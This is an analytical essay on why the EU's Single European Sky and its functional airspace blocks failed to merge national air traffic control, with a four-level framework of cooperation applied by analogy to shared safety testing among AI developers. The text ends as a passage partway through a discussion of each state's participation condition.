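# Why the Single European Sky stalled, and what that suggests for shared safety testing among AI developers

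## Europe's air traffic control and the question for AI developers

The Single European Sky is a European Union programme to make air traffic control work across national borders. The EU passed its first laws for it in 2004 and its most recent in 2024. In those twenty years European states agreed common rules, set up joint bodies and accepted several shared services, but they did not merge the national organisations that control the traffic. The European Parliament, in its fact sheet *Air transport*, describes full integration as "still far from complete".

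AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are deciding how much of their safety work to do together. Each has its own systems and reasons to keep control of them, and each would have to choose what to hand over. Europe's airspace is a long and well-documented case of that choice. Because the case involves governments and monopolies, applying it to competing companies is an inference that needs an argument at each step.

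### What air traffic control does

Controllers on the ground keep aircraft a safe distance apart, which is called separation and is the best-known part of air traffic control. *Single European Sky* (2017), a report by the EU's audit body, the European Court of Auditors, lists two others: balancing the number of flights against the number that controllers can handle, and supplying information such as weather and the state of navigational aids. Separation continues minute by minute while aircraft are in the air, whereas balancing mostly happens before take-off. If too many flights plan to cross the same airspace at the same hour, some have to wait on the ground.

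A controller can watch only so many aircraft at once, so airspace is divided into sectors, each with its own controllers and radio frequency. A control centre is a facility whose controllers manage many adjoining sectors and keep aircraft apart as they fly between airports.

States built Europe's air traffic control one country at a time. Each state has to provide the services that keep flights safe in its own sovereign airspace, as Eurocontrol's *The funding of air navigation services* (2021) notes, and most states gave the job to a single organisation, the national provider. According to the auditors, this had three consequences: sectors and control centres followed national borders, each provider used its own procedures and custom-made equipment, and each had a near-monopoly, while the airlines that paid it competed hard with one another. In 2014, Eurocontrol's member states had 63 control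 centres and 37 civil providers for traffic between airports.

Several other bodies surround the national provider:

- **The supervisory authority** is the national body that certifies the provider and oversees it.
- **The European Commission**, the EU's executive, proposes the laws of the Single European Sky and is responsible for carrying them out. A committee of member states gives opinions on its detailed rules and can block or delay some of them.
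- **Eurocontrol** is an organisation of 41 states, separate from the EU. It runs the Network Manager, the Europe-wide function that balances flights against the capacity of all control centres. It also bills airlines and operates one control centre of its own, at Maastricht in the Netherlands.
- **Airlines** use the service and pay for it.

Eurocontrol is much older than the EU programme. Six states signed its founding treaty in December 1960, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*EUROCONTROL International Convention relating to co-operation for the Safety of Air Navigation*). Eurocontrol's membership also still differs from the EU's. Britain remains a full member of Eurocontrol but, having left the EU, has only a rotating place on the board that guides the Network Manager, according to *Visualisation of air traffic in the European network* (2026) by NATS, Britain's national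 provider. A provider that controls traffic on both sides of the UK–EU border now needs certificates from both sets of regulators, although the safety rules are still largely the same.

### One flight, several providers

When an airline files a flight plan from Brussels to Geneva, the Network Manager compares it, along with everyone else's, with the capacity that national providers have declared for their control centres. If a French centre on the route is short of controllers that morning, the Network Manager gives the flight a later take-off time, and the aircraft waits in Brussels. The gap between the take-off time the airline requested and the one it received is called en-route delay. The Network Manager imposes this delay but has no power to hire French controllers.

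Once the aircraft moves, controllers hand it from one to the next. NATS's *A great relay race in the skies* (2013) describes a flight from London to New York, which takes about 16 controllers. One clears the flight to depart, another directs it towards the runway and a third handles the take-off. A controller at a separate centre then guides the climb, and others direct the aircraft from sector to sector.

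Belgian controllers are the first to handle a flight from Brussels to Geneva. If the aircraft climbs high enough before the border, they pass it to the Maastricht centre. That centre manages the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, as its director, John Santurbano, explains in *A unique opportunity to accelerate development*. French controllers take over next, and Swiss controllers bring the flight into Geneva.

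*A Single European Sky* (2002), a European Commission brochure arguing for reform, reported that a pilot on this route had to change radio frequency nine times. The figure is a little misleading. On the path just described, control passes between organisations only three times. The other changes are between controllers in the same organisation, and a single European provider would still need many of them. Fewer and better-placed sectors could reduce the count, but no reform could bring it down to one.

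The money follows the aircraft. Each state on the route earns a charge, and the airline pays the total:

*total charge = the sum, over all states crossed, of distance factor × weight factor × unit rate*

Under the conditions published by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, a flight through several states incurs a single charge equal to the sum of each state's share. The distance factor reflects how far the aircraft flew in that state's airspace, and since January 2020 it has depended on the route actually flown. The weight factor rises with the aircraft's weight. The unit rate is the price airlines pay per unit of distance and weight in a charging zone, which is usually a country.

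An airline therefore receives one bill a month from Eurocontrol, whether it crosses one country or ten, and Eurocontrol passes each country its share. In 2025 Eurocontrol collected and distributed €13.2 billion from 11.1 million flights, according to its *How Route Charges fund air navigation services in Europe*, or about €1,200 a flight. Each country has its own rate and receives the income from its own airspace, so when a flight shifts to a neighbour's airspace, the fee goes to the neighbour. These charges supply around 96 per cent of the revenue that providers need for their en-route services.

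### From the delays of 1999 to the law of 2024

Air traffic in Europe grew quickly in the 1990s, and control capacity lagged behind. By 1999, en-route delay had reached an average of almost five minutes per flight. That average includes flights that left on time, so delayed flights waited far longer. The European Parliament dates the start of the Single European Sky to 1999.

Eurocontrol had been trying to fix the problem for a decade. A 2002 Commission brochure complained that Eurocontrol could not enforce its decisions on national governments, even when they had agreed to them, and that states had applied many of its initiatives unevenly or not at all. EU law promised to make such decisions enforceable. But the same brochure assured governments that they would still decide who provides air traffic services on their territory, so the reform began without changing the power that kept the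 national providers in existence.

The EU adopted the first package of laws in 2004. It introduced functional airspace blocks, groups of neighbouring states that were to organise their airspace around traffic rather than borders. A second package, in 2009, added the performance scheme, which set targets for national providers on safety, environment, capacity and cost over fixed periods. The 2009 package also created the role of Network Manager, which the Commission gave to Eurocontrol in 2011.

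The next step took much longer. The Commission proposed new rules in 2013, but talks between member states and the Parliament stalled soon after the Parliament settled its position in 2014. The Commission proposed a revised text in 2020. The two sides agreed in March 2024, and the EU published the law, Regulation 2024/2803, that November. *Single European Sky (SES)*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, lists making air traffic management less fragmented as the law's first objective, which was also the purpose of the 2004 laws.

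### What stalled

The Single European Sky fell short on defragmentation, capacity and cost. Defragmentation means replacing separate national services with fewer, larger or cross-border ones. The auditors looked for merged control centres, cross-border services run by a single provider, and common charging zones. They found that no functional airspace block had achieved defragmentation.

The EU's capacity target was an en-route delay of no more than half a minute per flight. Europe never met it up to 2016, when the auditors' figures end. Delay that year was about twice the target, though still far lower than in 1999. The ambition announced in 2005 was to halve what airlines pay for air traffic management, but unit rates fell by 4 per cent between 2011 and 2016.

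Some of that shortfall reflects poor forecasting. The programme's planning documents assumed that traffic would grow by 5 to 7 per cent a year, but it grew by about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2016. As a result, there was no need to triple capacity, another 2005 goal, and there were fewer flights than expected to share the costs. The Commission also told the auditors that delays and costs had at least held steady since 2011.

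In summer 2026 Europe handled a record 35,959 flights a day, 2.4 per cent more than a year earlier, and delays from flow management fell by 17 per cent, according to Eurocontrol figures in Ecorazzi's *European aviation posts busiest summer on record in 2026* (2026). This is not evidence that European air traffic control has become less fragmented, because delays can fall while its structure stays the same.

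Basic flight safety did not stall along with the Single European Sky. The Commission had argued in 2002 that a fragmented system put Europe's safety record at risk, and it complained that providers were not sharing information about incidents. But even severe critics of the present structure do not describe it as unsafe. In *Take advantage of the crisis to reinvent European air traffic control*, Baumgartner, Andribet and Garot (2021) called for an ambitious redesign, but they judged that European control on the whole does its job, above all on safety, and that its inefficiencies are structural. Baumgartner is a controller in Geneva and a former president of the international controllers' federation, and the other two are former directors of Eurocontrol's research centre. States could decline to merge their services and still run safe ones, and the resulting delays and expense fell largely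 on airlines and passengers.

### The question for AI developers

AI developers test their models before release for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and each company mostly tests its own. In a joint evaluation, rival developers share tests, access to models or results, so that one may find a fault that another has missed. Incident sharing means telling other developers or an authority about failures, attacks and dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer that discovers a new way to bypass a model's safeguards could warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness.

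Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure could push AI developers into a race to the bottom on safety, and that voluntary coordination, including joint testing and information sharing, could reduce catastrophic risks. Felstead worries that competition law may deter even cooperation that is plainly beneficial.

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He said such coordination had ample precedent and cited the airline industry, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States, according to The Straits Times'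 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 and without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

Lehane's comparison is fair but limited. Airlines compete for customers, as AI developers do, and it is encouraging that their industry still helps its members on safety. But aviation also includes the national air traffic control providers, and Europe made a harder request of them, which was to let someone else do part of their core work or decide how they did it. The providers do not compete with each other, so they did not face one obvious obstacle to pooling, but they still kept their control centres. Whether AI developers would find pooling easier depends on exactly what they ask of each other.

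### Four levels of authority

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a telephone call to a transfer of power. We can divide it into four levels by what a party gives up and by its retained authority, meaning the decisions it still makes for itself after joining.

| Level | What the parties do | Retained authority | Example in European airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Tell each other what they know | Every decision about how to act on it | One control centre tells the next about an approaching flight |
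| Adopting common methods | Do their own work by the same rules | Who does the work, and how to respond to the results | Common licensing requirements for controllers |
| Using a common service | Let one body do the work for all | The policy behind the service, and sometimes its price | Eurocontrol's monthly bill to airlines |
| Accepting a binding decision | Carry out a decision even if they would have chosen otherwise | Whatever the decision does not cover | EU targets for delay and cost, once adopted |

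Incident sharing, in its simplest form, is an exchange of information. Two developers that run the same tests and score them the same way have adopted common methods. If they paid one laboratory to test all their models, they would be using a common service, and each could still release a model that had done badly. A decision would be binding only if it could oblige a developer to delay or change a release. A new standards body could work at any of these levels, depending on the powers its members give it.

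Parties do not have to move through the levels in order. EU targets can bind a state that shares no control centre with its neighbours, though the Commission needs member states' support to adopt them. Route charges use a common formula and a common bill, but the unit rate differs by country. States also allow aircraft to be detained when an airline fails to pay, but this enforcement applies to airlines and does not constrain the states' own decisions.

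The function states share matters as much as the level at which they share it. Billing through Eurocontrol and air traffic control from Maastricht are both common services. A state that joins the billing service hands over its invoicing, whereas Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Germany let a shared organisation in Maastricht keep the aircraft above them apart.

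## How functional airspace blocks were set up and what they delivered

Functional airspace blocks were the part of the Single European Sky that dealt most directly with national borders. In 2001 the European Commission proposed large cross-border control areas and wanted to decide their layout itself. By December 2012, the deadline for every member state to belong to a block, governments could argue that a cooperation agreement with their neighbours was enough. Most of that change was in the wording of the law and came before most of the blocks existed.

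### How the law changed between 2001 and 2009

The European Commission (2001) adopted its proposals on 10 October 2001 and hoped to have a single sky by the end of 2004. For the upper airspace, where airliners cruise, it wanted to merge the national zones into one and divide that zone into control areas drawn regardless of national borders. National providers would work with Eurocontrol to propose the size and position of each area. The Commission would then decide, keeping the number of areas to a minimum, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal.

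A Commission paper of the same year, quoted by the European Court of Auditors, described control centres "responsible for an optimal size of airspace". With that power, the Commission could have moved airspace from a centre in one country to one in another.

National ministers amended this part of the plan in the Council, which passes EU laws jointly with the Parliament. According to the Parliament's record of the negotiations, the Commission accepted the amendments as a whole but regretted those on blocks, because they left EU institutions less able to intervene.

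The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 551/2004* (2004), the law that followed, still ordered that the upper airspace "shall be reconfigured into functional airspace blocks", and still called for their design to follow operational needs rather than borders. But states could now create a block only if all those whose airspace it covered agreed, or if a single state declared one over its own territory. Each cross-border agreement had to explain how a member could leave. States that disagreed could jointly ask the committee of member states for an opinion, which they had to consider but did not have to follow. Any change to a route or a sector also needed the approval of the state responsible for that airspace.

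The 2004 law set no deadline for forming blocks and omitted the earlier phrase about control centres of optimal size. When the Commission reviewed progress in March 2007, it was already preparing to amend the law, according to the Parliament's summary of that review.

The amendment came two years later, in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1070/2009* (2009). It made blocks more binding in one respect but less ambitious in another. States had to take all necessary measures to implement their blocks by 4 December 2012 and ensure that national laws on ownership or location did not prevent a foreign provider from serving their airspace.

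At the same time, lawmakers rewrote the definition of a functional airspace block. The 2004 version had aimed at more integrated management of the airspace. The new one called for "enhanced cooperation among air navigation service providers or, where appropriate, an integrated provider" (as reproduced by EU Monitor, a legislative database). A single provider serving several countries was now optional. According to the auditors, the amendment also dropped the requirement to divide a common European upper region into blocks, and the new list of conditions did not explicitly require providers to work across borders.

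### What states had to do and what they could choose

From 2009, EU law required every member state to join a functional airspace block by December 2012, but governments kept most of the decisions about what a block did.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 550/2004* (2004), as amended in 2009, states chose their own partners, since a block still needed mutual agreement. They then had to jointly designate "one or more" providers for it, but could name their existing national providers. The Commission and other governments could comment on a planned block, but their comments were only advisory. The Commission could appoint a coordinator to help with difficult negotiations, but the coordinator could step in only if all the member states concerned asked.

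The law required the finished block to have a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the new arrangement would be safe. The block also had to "enable optimum use of airspace", and a cost-benefit analysis had to justify it by its "overall added value". These requirements were binding, but the law set no numerical targets for them, such as how many control centres a block should have, how much it should save or how far it should shorten routes. If the Commission thought that a block fell short, its first step under the regulation was a dialogue with the states concerned to try to reach a consensus.

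An obligation of this kind could produce the same result among AI developers. A law or agreement might require every developer to join a joint evaluation body but not specify which models they had to submit or what would follow from a bad result. All of them could comply, and outsiders would still not know whether any model had been seriously tested. This is an argument by analogy, but it suggests examining members' duties before counting how many have joined.

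States formed nine blocks. Five of them had only two members, so even a complete merger inside every block would have left many borders in place.

| Block | Members | Did the Commission open proceedings by 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| FABEC (Europe Central) | Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Switzerland | Yes, against the five EU members |
| FABCE (Central Europe) | Austria, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia | Yes, against the six EU members |
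| BlueMed | Cyprus, Greece, Italy, Malta | Yes |
| Danube | Bulgaria, Romania | Yes |
| Baltic | Lithuania, Poland | Yes |
| South West | Portugal, Spain | Yes |
| UK–Ireland | Ireland, United Kingdom | Yes |
| Danish–Swedish | Denmark, Sweden | No |
| North European | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Norway | No |

Denmark and Sweden planned the closest thing to an integrated provider. In December 2009 their two national providers set up a jointly owned company, NUAC, to run the control centres at Copenhagen, Malmö and Stockholm, according to a document published by the Norwegian Government. The plan did not merge the three centres, and the two countries did not intend to create a joint supervisory authority.

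### The Commission's dispute with the states

The Commission began to press governments as soon as the deadline had passed. It sent formal questions to 25 of the EU's 27 member states, a step that comes before legal action, as an official at one national regulator confirmed in AIN's *EC Takes States to Task over Single Sky Progress* (2013). Siim Kallas, the transport commissioner, complained that the blocks "exist only on paper", according to Aviation News Online's *EU urges member states failing on SES*.

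To take legal action against a member state, the Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, and the state has two months to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can issue a reasoned opinion setting out the alleged breach. It can take the state to the EU's Court of Justice only after issuing that opinion.

The Commission first targeted Italy, Cyprus and Greece, in September 2013, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus, Italy and Greece airspace block infringements* (2013). In April 2014 it formally asked the five EU members of FABEC to improve their block. Later that year it wrote to 18 more states, from six blocks, which MaltaToday's *Infringement procedures over common airspace management* lists. Its 2014 actions thus covered 23 of the 28 countries then in the EU. ATW's *EC again warns member states to implement Functional Airspace Blocks* reported that the Commission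 later warned the FABEC states a second time and explicitly threatened to take them to the Court.

The Commission and the states disagreed about what the law required. In 2013 the Commission asked how a block could organise airspace independently of borders when the structure of the providers and the flight information regions (the official zones into which states divide their airspace) had not changed. The states replied that they had satisfied the law by creating joint structures and coordination mechanisms. The auditors, who describe the exchange, observed that phrases such as "optimum use" gave governments ample room for interpretation.

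In a 2015 report to the Parliament and the Council, *Implementation and progress of the Single European Sky*, the Commission found that all nine blocks existed but had not achieved their operational aims. It estimated the resulting extra cost to airlines and their customers at close to €5 billion a year.

That figure is too high to use as an estimate of what the blocks could have saved. AviTrader's *5 countries threatened with legal action over the EU's Single European Sky* linked the same €5 billion to flights that were on average 42 kilometres longer than necessary. But borders are only one reason for longer flights. Airlines also divert around bad weather and military areas, and some choose longer routes through countries that charge less. An earlier study for Eurocontrol, which the auditors cite, estimated the cost of fragmentation alone at €0.9 billion to €1.4 billion a year. Almost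 half of that came from buying, developing and operating technical systems separately, which states could partly address without moving any airspace.

By the time of the 2017 audit, the Commission had not taken any of the cases to the Court of Justice. The main reason is probably the law's vague wording. Judges would have had to decide how much cooperation amounted to optimum use of the airspace, and the law gave them no threshold. A ruling would also have had limited effect, because each block depended on agreement among its members. A ruling against France, for example, could not have forced Germany and Belgium to accept a new design.

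The pressure had some effect. In its 2015 report, the Commission said that a few states had taken suitable corrective measures and that others had presented credible plans. But it did not expect a complete solution, and five years later it proposed removing the obligation its cases were based on.

### FABEC: a large forecast and a coordination platform

FABEC is the best block to examine because it had the most to gain. Its six states cover the busy airspace between Paris, Amsterdam, Frankfurt, Munich, Brussels and Zurich, and handle more than half of Europe's traffic.

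Before they signed a treaty, the six states and their providers commissioned a feasibility study, FABEC's *Creating the Functional Airspace Block Europe Central* (2008). Up to 230 experts worked on it for 18 months. They assumed that traffic would grow by 50 per cent by 2018. If each country carried on as before, they expected a third of flights to be delayed that year, by an average of 17 minutes each. If the six worked together as a block, they expected 1 per cent of flights to be delayed, by six minutes.

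The cost goal was for total spending to rise by no more than 25 per cent while traffic rose by 50 per cent. Spending per unit of traffic would then fall to about 83 per cent of its earlier level (1.25 ÷ 1.5), hence the study's target of a 17 per cent cut. Meeting the target therefore depended heavily on traffic growth. If traffic had stayed flat, a provider would have had to cut its total spending by 17 per cent to meet it.

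The study estimated the overall benefit at between €3.6 billion and €9.8 billion by 2025. This is a net present value, which means gains minus costs, with later amounts given less weight. When the states signed their treaty, the public announcement gave a single figure of €7 billion, near the middle of the range (International Airport Review, *Functional Airspace Block*, 2010). Most of this benefit was supposed to come from more efficient routes and lower fuel consumption. The announcement included the caveat that the calculation predated the financial crisis.

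The experts also saw that separate charges would hinder better routes. A state loses income when a route moves into a neighbour's airspace, and airlines may fly further to avoid a high unit rate. The study recommended making all six countries a single charging zone, with pooled costs, one unit rate and income divided in proportion to each country's costs. A straighter route could then move traffic from one country to another without changing each country's share of the income.

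For the organisation of the block, the study considered three models:

- **Contractual cooperation.** National providers stay independent and agree on improvements in a joint committee, and each one carries them out in its own organisation.
- **An alliance.** Providers stay independent but create joint bodies for some tasks, which could include shared air traffic control units.
- **A single provider.** One organisation controls traffic throughout the six countries.

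The experts recommended starting with looser cooperation and deepening it over time. They thought a single provider "might be a necessary enabler" for the full operational improvements but wanted more research before saying so firmly. The states had therefore heard in 2008 that the most modest model might not produce everything in the forecast.

Ministers and senior military representatives signed the treaty in Brussels on 2 December 2010. It set up a council of civil and military representatives to govern the block, and the six supervisory authorities agreed to work together. The states were then still studying a common entity to carry out some functions for all of them, and hoped to decide on it by July 2011. The treaty came into force on 1 June 2013, half a year after the legal deadline.

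In one early year, the providers introduced 115 new night routes, mostly across borders, which could save airlines 1.5 million kilometres of flying and 4,800 tonnes of fuel a year. This is a small saving for a block of this size. Spread over the roughly 6 million flights that FABEC now handles each year, it comes to about 250 metres a flight. The feasibility study had set a target of 10 kilometres a flight by 2018.

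The forecast's main assumption was that traffic would grow, and it soon proved wrong. Across the EU, traffic in 2012–2014 was almost unchanged from 2007, according to the Commission's 2015 report. With fewer flights than expected, the block had less congestion to relieve, so part of the €7 billion could never have materialised, however well the six states cooperated.

On the treaty's fifteenth anniversary, FABEC (2025) called itself "a successful coordination platform". It reported that controllers in the region handle about 55 per cent of European traffic, and cited a common performance plan and improvements in safety, efficiency and sustainability. Its statement gave figures for the region's size and traffic but none for the delay, distance or money the block had saved. The chief executives of the national providers still meet as a board. Of the three models studied in 2008, today's arrangement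 looks most like contractual cooperation.

### What the auditors found in 2017

The auditors visited five countries, each in a different one of the nine blocks: Spain, France (the largest member of FABEC), Hungary, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In each country they spoke to the responsible ministry, the supervisory authority and the national provider.

The auditors found working committees and procedures, mostly for technical and regulatory questions. But no block had merged its control centres or created a common charging zone, so FABEC's own recommendation of a single unit rate had made no progress in nine years. The auditors attributed the lack of commitment to governments' concerns about sovereignty and about their national providers' revenue and staff.

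None of the countries could give a precise estimate of what it had cost to create or run its block, and none of the organisations visited could demonstrate a tangible benefit to airlines. Some blocks had joint performance targets, but these were mostly sums of the national targets, so they did not measure what the block itself had contributed.

Integra, a consultancy, similarly found in its *Study on Functional Airspace Blocks* (2017) that the blocks had not met the main policy aims of the law despite "the substantial efforts undertaken for their implementation", in a passage quoted by the European Court of Auditors. This finding makes it harder to blame a lack of effort. The work had gone into cooperation instead of the changes that the Commission originally wanted.

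These findings are strong evidence that the blocks did not restructure European air traffic control, but weaker evidence on whether they were useful at all. The blocks may have had unmeasured benefits, but nobody had recorded a baseline that could show them.

### The case for the blocks

Supporters of the blocks point to improvements that do not require a merger. One is free route airspace, in which an airline can plan its own path between an entry point and an exit point instead of following fixed airways. Aircraft remain under air traffic control throughout. The benefit grows if the area covers several countries, because flights do not have to return to a fixed point at each border. Several blocks have worked on this, and the Central European and UK–Ireland blocks have also coordinated technical upgrades that EU law requires.

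Air forces reserve airspace for training, and a badly placed area can force civil flights into a detour. If neighbouring countries plan together, they have more places to put a training area and can keep it away from the busiest routes. FABEC's 2008 study designed civil routes and military areas together, although it found some places where civil and military needs still conflicted. Military representatives sat on the block's governing council, which gave them a regular place to work on such conflicts.

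The study also described an advantage in moving the boundaries between sectors. Handing an aircraft to another controller takes work, and a boundary that follows a national border may put the handover in the middle of a busy crossing point. Neighbouring countries can agree to move the handover somewhere quieter while each keeps its own controllers and centres.

Bulgaria and Romania still use their Danube block in this practical way. *DANUBE FAB strengthens operational and strategic cooperation under the SES2+ framework* (2025), from the Bulgarian national provider BULATSA, describes meetings of the block's providers and its governing council in Bucharest in November 2025. The two countries decided that free route airspace and coordination with other blocks had matured enough to become permanent activities. They also reviewed their work in EU research on planning a flight's whole path in advance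 and on better data exchange, and began preparing a new programme for the coming years.

The blocks probably contributed to this cooperation, but it is difficult to say how much. The auditors found that providers had cooperated before the blocks existed and were doing similar work with partners outside them, in alliances that no law required. Free route airspace would probably have spread to some extent without the blocks. But the blocks gave ministries, regulators and air forces a permanent forum, which may have made some agreements easier, particularly for smaller countries.

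Another defence of the blocks is that technology had overtaken the idea, but this does not explain their results, because states had declined to restructure long before the newer technology was ready. The *Future Airspace Architecture Proposal* (2019) described the blocks as a response to fragmentation that dated from "a radically different technology landscape". It proposed using newer systems to make services less dependent on local equipment. This is a good argument for changing the policy, because if controllers could work with data from anywhere, countries might share capacity without first agreeing on which centre to close.

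### The end of the obligation

States still had to form blocks while the Commission's 2013 proposal was stalled. According to the European Parliament, the revised text of September 2020 removed the provisions on mandatory blocks. The Commission had stopped trying to strengthen the blocks through EU law, but the Parliament and the Council still needed more than two and a half years to agree after they began negotiating in July 2021.

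The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2803* refers to functional airspace blocks as "formerly established". Its introductory recitals allow states to continue their cooperation as long as it does not hinder the regulation. States may also choose to submit joint performance plans. A joint plan should include at least one shared target and some cross-border initiatives, and states should consider buying equipment together and setting up joint governance.

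The 2024 law also appears to be less strict about national restrictions against foreign providers. From 2009, states had to stop certain ownership and location rules from blocking cross-border services. Under the new law's recitals, they should do so where a restriction is unjustified, judged case by case. That gives a government more room to defend a rule that favours its own provider, although how much more depends on how the Commission and the courts apply the law.

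The European Union Aviation Safety Agency judged that the reform had made "only modest progress" and left many issues unresolved. It credited the new law with strengthening economic regulation, which now has a permanent expert board to advise the Commission on performance.

On 5 May 2026 the transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas, invited the industry to Brussels to review the first year of the new rules. The European Commission's *Commissioner Tzitzikostas meets aviation stakeholders to discuss modernising Europe's air traffic management* (2026) still listed fragmented airspace as a cause of delay, along with staff shortages and ageing infrastructure. The planned remedies included financial support, stronger enforcement of EU rules, new technology and the performance scheme, but not functional airspace blocks.

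Interest in regional cooperation has continued without the legal duty. In July 2026 an industry forum in Budapest, hosted by the Hungarian national provider, called for more cooperation within and between regions, supported by clear priorities and "a robust legal framework", according to HungaroControl's *The ATM Networker* (2026).

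## Why national providers kept their own control centres

Functional airspace blocks left the national control centres in place, although Europe could probably have saved money by merging some of them. Airlines would have received most of the savings, while governments, national providers and their staff would have borne the losses. No merger could go ahead without the governments' consent.

### What separation costs

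Fragmentation cost €880 million to €1.4 billion a year, according to the 2004 study cited by the European Court of Auditors. European air traffic management cost about €7 billion a year in total, according to Airport Technology, a trade publication, so fragmentation accounted for an eighth to a fifth of the total. The EU aimed to halve the cost to airlines, and ending fragmentation entirely would have achieved at most two-fifths of that cut.

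Adler, Hanany and Proost explain in *Managing Change in European Air Traffic Control Provision* that much of the extra cost comes from duplicated equipment, procedures and training, since most providers train most of their own staff. Most European providers are also small, with fewer than 500,000 flights a year and no more than ten sectors.

Small centres waste capacity at quiet times. Two neighbouring centres may both have few flights at night, but each still needs its own controllers on duty. The auditors suggested that one centre could manage its neighbour's airspace at those times, which would save money without closing either centre.

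In 2023 European providers spent €460 per flight-hour, of which €308 went on support, meaning everything except employing controllers, according to Eurocontrol's *ATM Cost-Effectiveness (ACE)*. In principle, neighbouring providers could save a good deal by sharing equipment and administration, even if every controller kept their job.

### How far the American comparison goes

Advocates of consolidation often point to the United States, where a single government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), controls traffic across the whole country. The auditors cited a Eurocontrol study with these figures for 2014:

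| | Eurocontrol states | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Flights controlled | 10 million | 15 million |
| En-route providers | 37 | 1 |
| Control centres | 63 | 23 |
| Controllers | 17,500 | 12,960 |
| Support staff | 38,800 | 18,540 |
| Flight hours per controller | 834 | 1,767 |

An American controller handled more than twice as many flight hours a year as a European one. Europe had 2.2 support staff for each controller, compared with 1.4 in the United States. One would expect this if 37 organisations each maintained their own equipment and administration.

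Part of the productivity gap between American and European controllers comes from working hours. In 2021 American controllers handled about 1.5 times as much traffic per hour on duty as European controllers, and they also worked longer hours, according to FAA and Eurocontrol's *Comparison of Air Traffic Management related operational and economic performance* (2024). The hourly figure probably exaggerates the normal difference, because the pandemic had left flight hours 45 per cent below their 2019 level in the Single European Sky area, compared with 20 per cent in the United States. Merging control centres would not make European controllers work longer, so it could close only some of the gap.

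The Eurocontrol Performance Review Commission (2007) tested whether the difference arises because European traffic is harder to control. It found equivalent traffic densities in a sample of control centres and concluded that complexity did not account for the difference.

The political difference is harder to dismiss. The FAA answers to one government, and about 80 per cent of American flights are domestic. If the agency moves traffic from one centre to another, no state loses income or authority. The American figures show what one organisation can do with a unified system, but they are little guide to what 37 organisations would have to give up to merge.

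Experts also disagree about how much money larger centres would save. The auditors found that larger European centres tended to be more productive. The Commission replied that it was too early to draw conclusions about economies of scale, and that some small centres cost less than bigger ones. *Efficiency losses through fragmentation?* (Standfuss, Fichert and colleagues, 2019) used data envelopment analysis, which compares each provider with the best performers using similar resources. It found that some airspaces would benefit from being larger, but that growth beyond a tipping point made them less efficient. This supports merging some small centres but not putting all of Europe under one centre.

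The American system also has serious weaknesses. In 2022 air traffic flow management held flights at the gate for an average of 1.0 minute in the United States and 2.2 minutes in Europe. But American flights lost 6.3 minutes to slow taxiing before take-off, compared with 2.9 in Europe. The FAA and Eurocontrol calculated that inefficiencies across all phases of flight totalled 11.8 minutes in the United States and 10.0 in Europe.

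Few American airports limit the number of scheduled flights, so aircraft queue on the taxiways when bad weather reduces capacity. American traffic had also recovered further from the pandemic by then, which makes Europe look better. The finding most relevant to control centres is that flights in Europe were five times more likely than American flights to wait at the gate because a centre on their route lacked capacity.

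A single provider does not guarantee falling costs either. Between 2006 and 2010 the American cost per controlled flight rose by 21.7 per cent, while Europe's unit cost fell slightly, according to ATC Network's *ATC Productivity Growing in Europe, but not Stateside*. The two measures are not identical, and American traffic was shrinking, which spread the fixed costs over fewer flights. From 2011 to 2019 costs per flight-hour fell by 18 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in the Single European Sky area. The FAA has also struggled to modernise. Airlines were reluctant to buy the onboard equipment for its NextGen technology programme, and in 2016 a government inspector still considered the programme's total costs, schedule and benefits uncertain.

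### Who loses when control centres merge

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, gives each state complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. A state can still have another body control its traffic, as four states do at Maastricht. But a government that closed its last control centre would depend on its neighbours during a strike, a political dispute or a war. Its air force might need foreign controllers to move civil aircraft out of the way at short notice. Governments can write guarantees into a treaty, but they may doubt that those guarantees would hold in a crisis.

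Money is a more measurable concern. In 2011 France's national provider earned €1.17 billion and the Dutch one €169 million, according to the data Adler and colleagues used. A merged organisation would still collect charges from airlines, but the governments would have to agree how to divide them. If the partners adopted a single unit rate, the one whose rate had been higher would earn less for every kilometre flown in its airspace.

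If control centres were combined, controllers and other staff could lose their jobs or have to move to another country. Adler and colleagues report that staff opposition made this impossible in FABEC. Controllers have considerable power to resist because nobody else can do their work at short notice. Strikes and other industrial action caused 13.6 per cent of Europe's en-route delay in 2016, and an estimated 13,000 flights were cancelled because of strike days. A minister who proposed closing a centre would face disruption immediately, years before the savings arrived.

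Governments can sometimes overcome this resistance, but they may prefer to do so without involving other countries. In 2010 Spain changed its controllers' working conditions by law. According to the auditors, this substantially reduced staff costs and brought them into line with the average of Europe's five main providers. Spain did this without a foreign partner or any loss of authority over its airspace.

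Existing equipment also discouraged mergers. A control centre depends on a flight data processing system, which works out where each aircraft should be and passes this to the controllers. These systems are expensive and last for many years. FABEC's providers had bought theirs at different times and signed long contracts with different suppliers. A provider that had just replaced its system would have had to write off the investment to match a neighbour's. This obstacle weakens as contracts expire, but only if neighbours coordinate their next purchases.

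### The participation condition

These losses explain why a merger could benefit Europe as a whole and still fail. Each government or provider asks whether it will be better off itself. It joins only if

*its share of the saving − its own loss + any transfer it receives ≥ 0*

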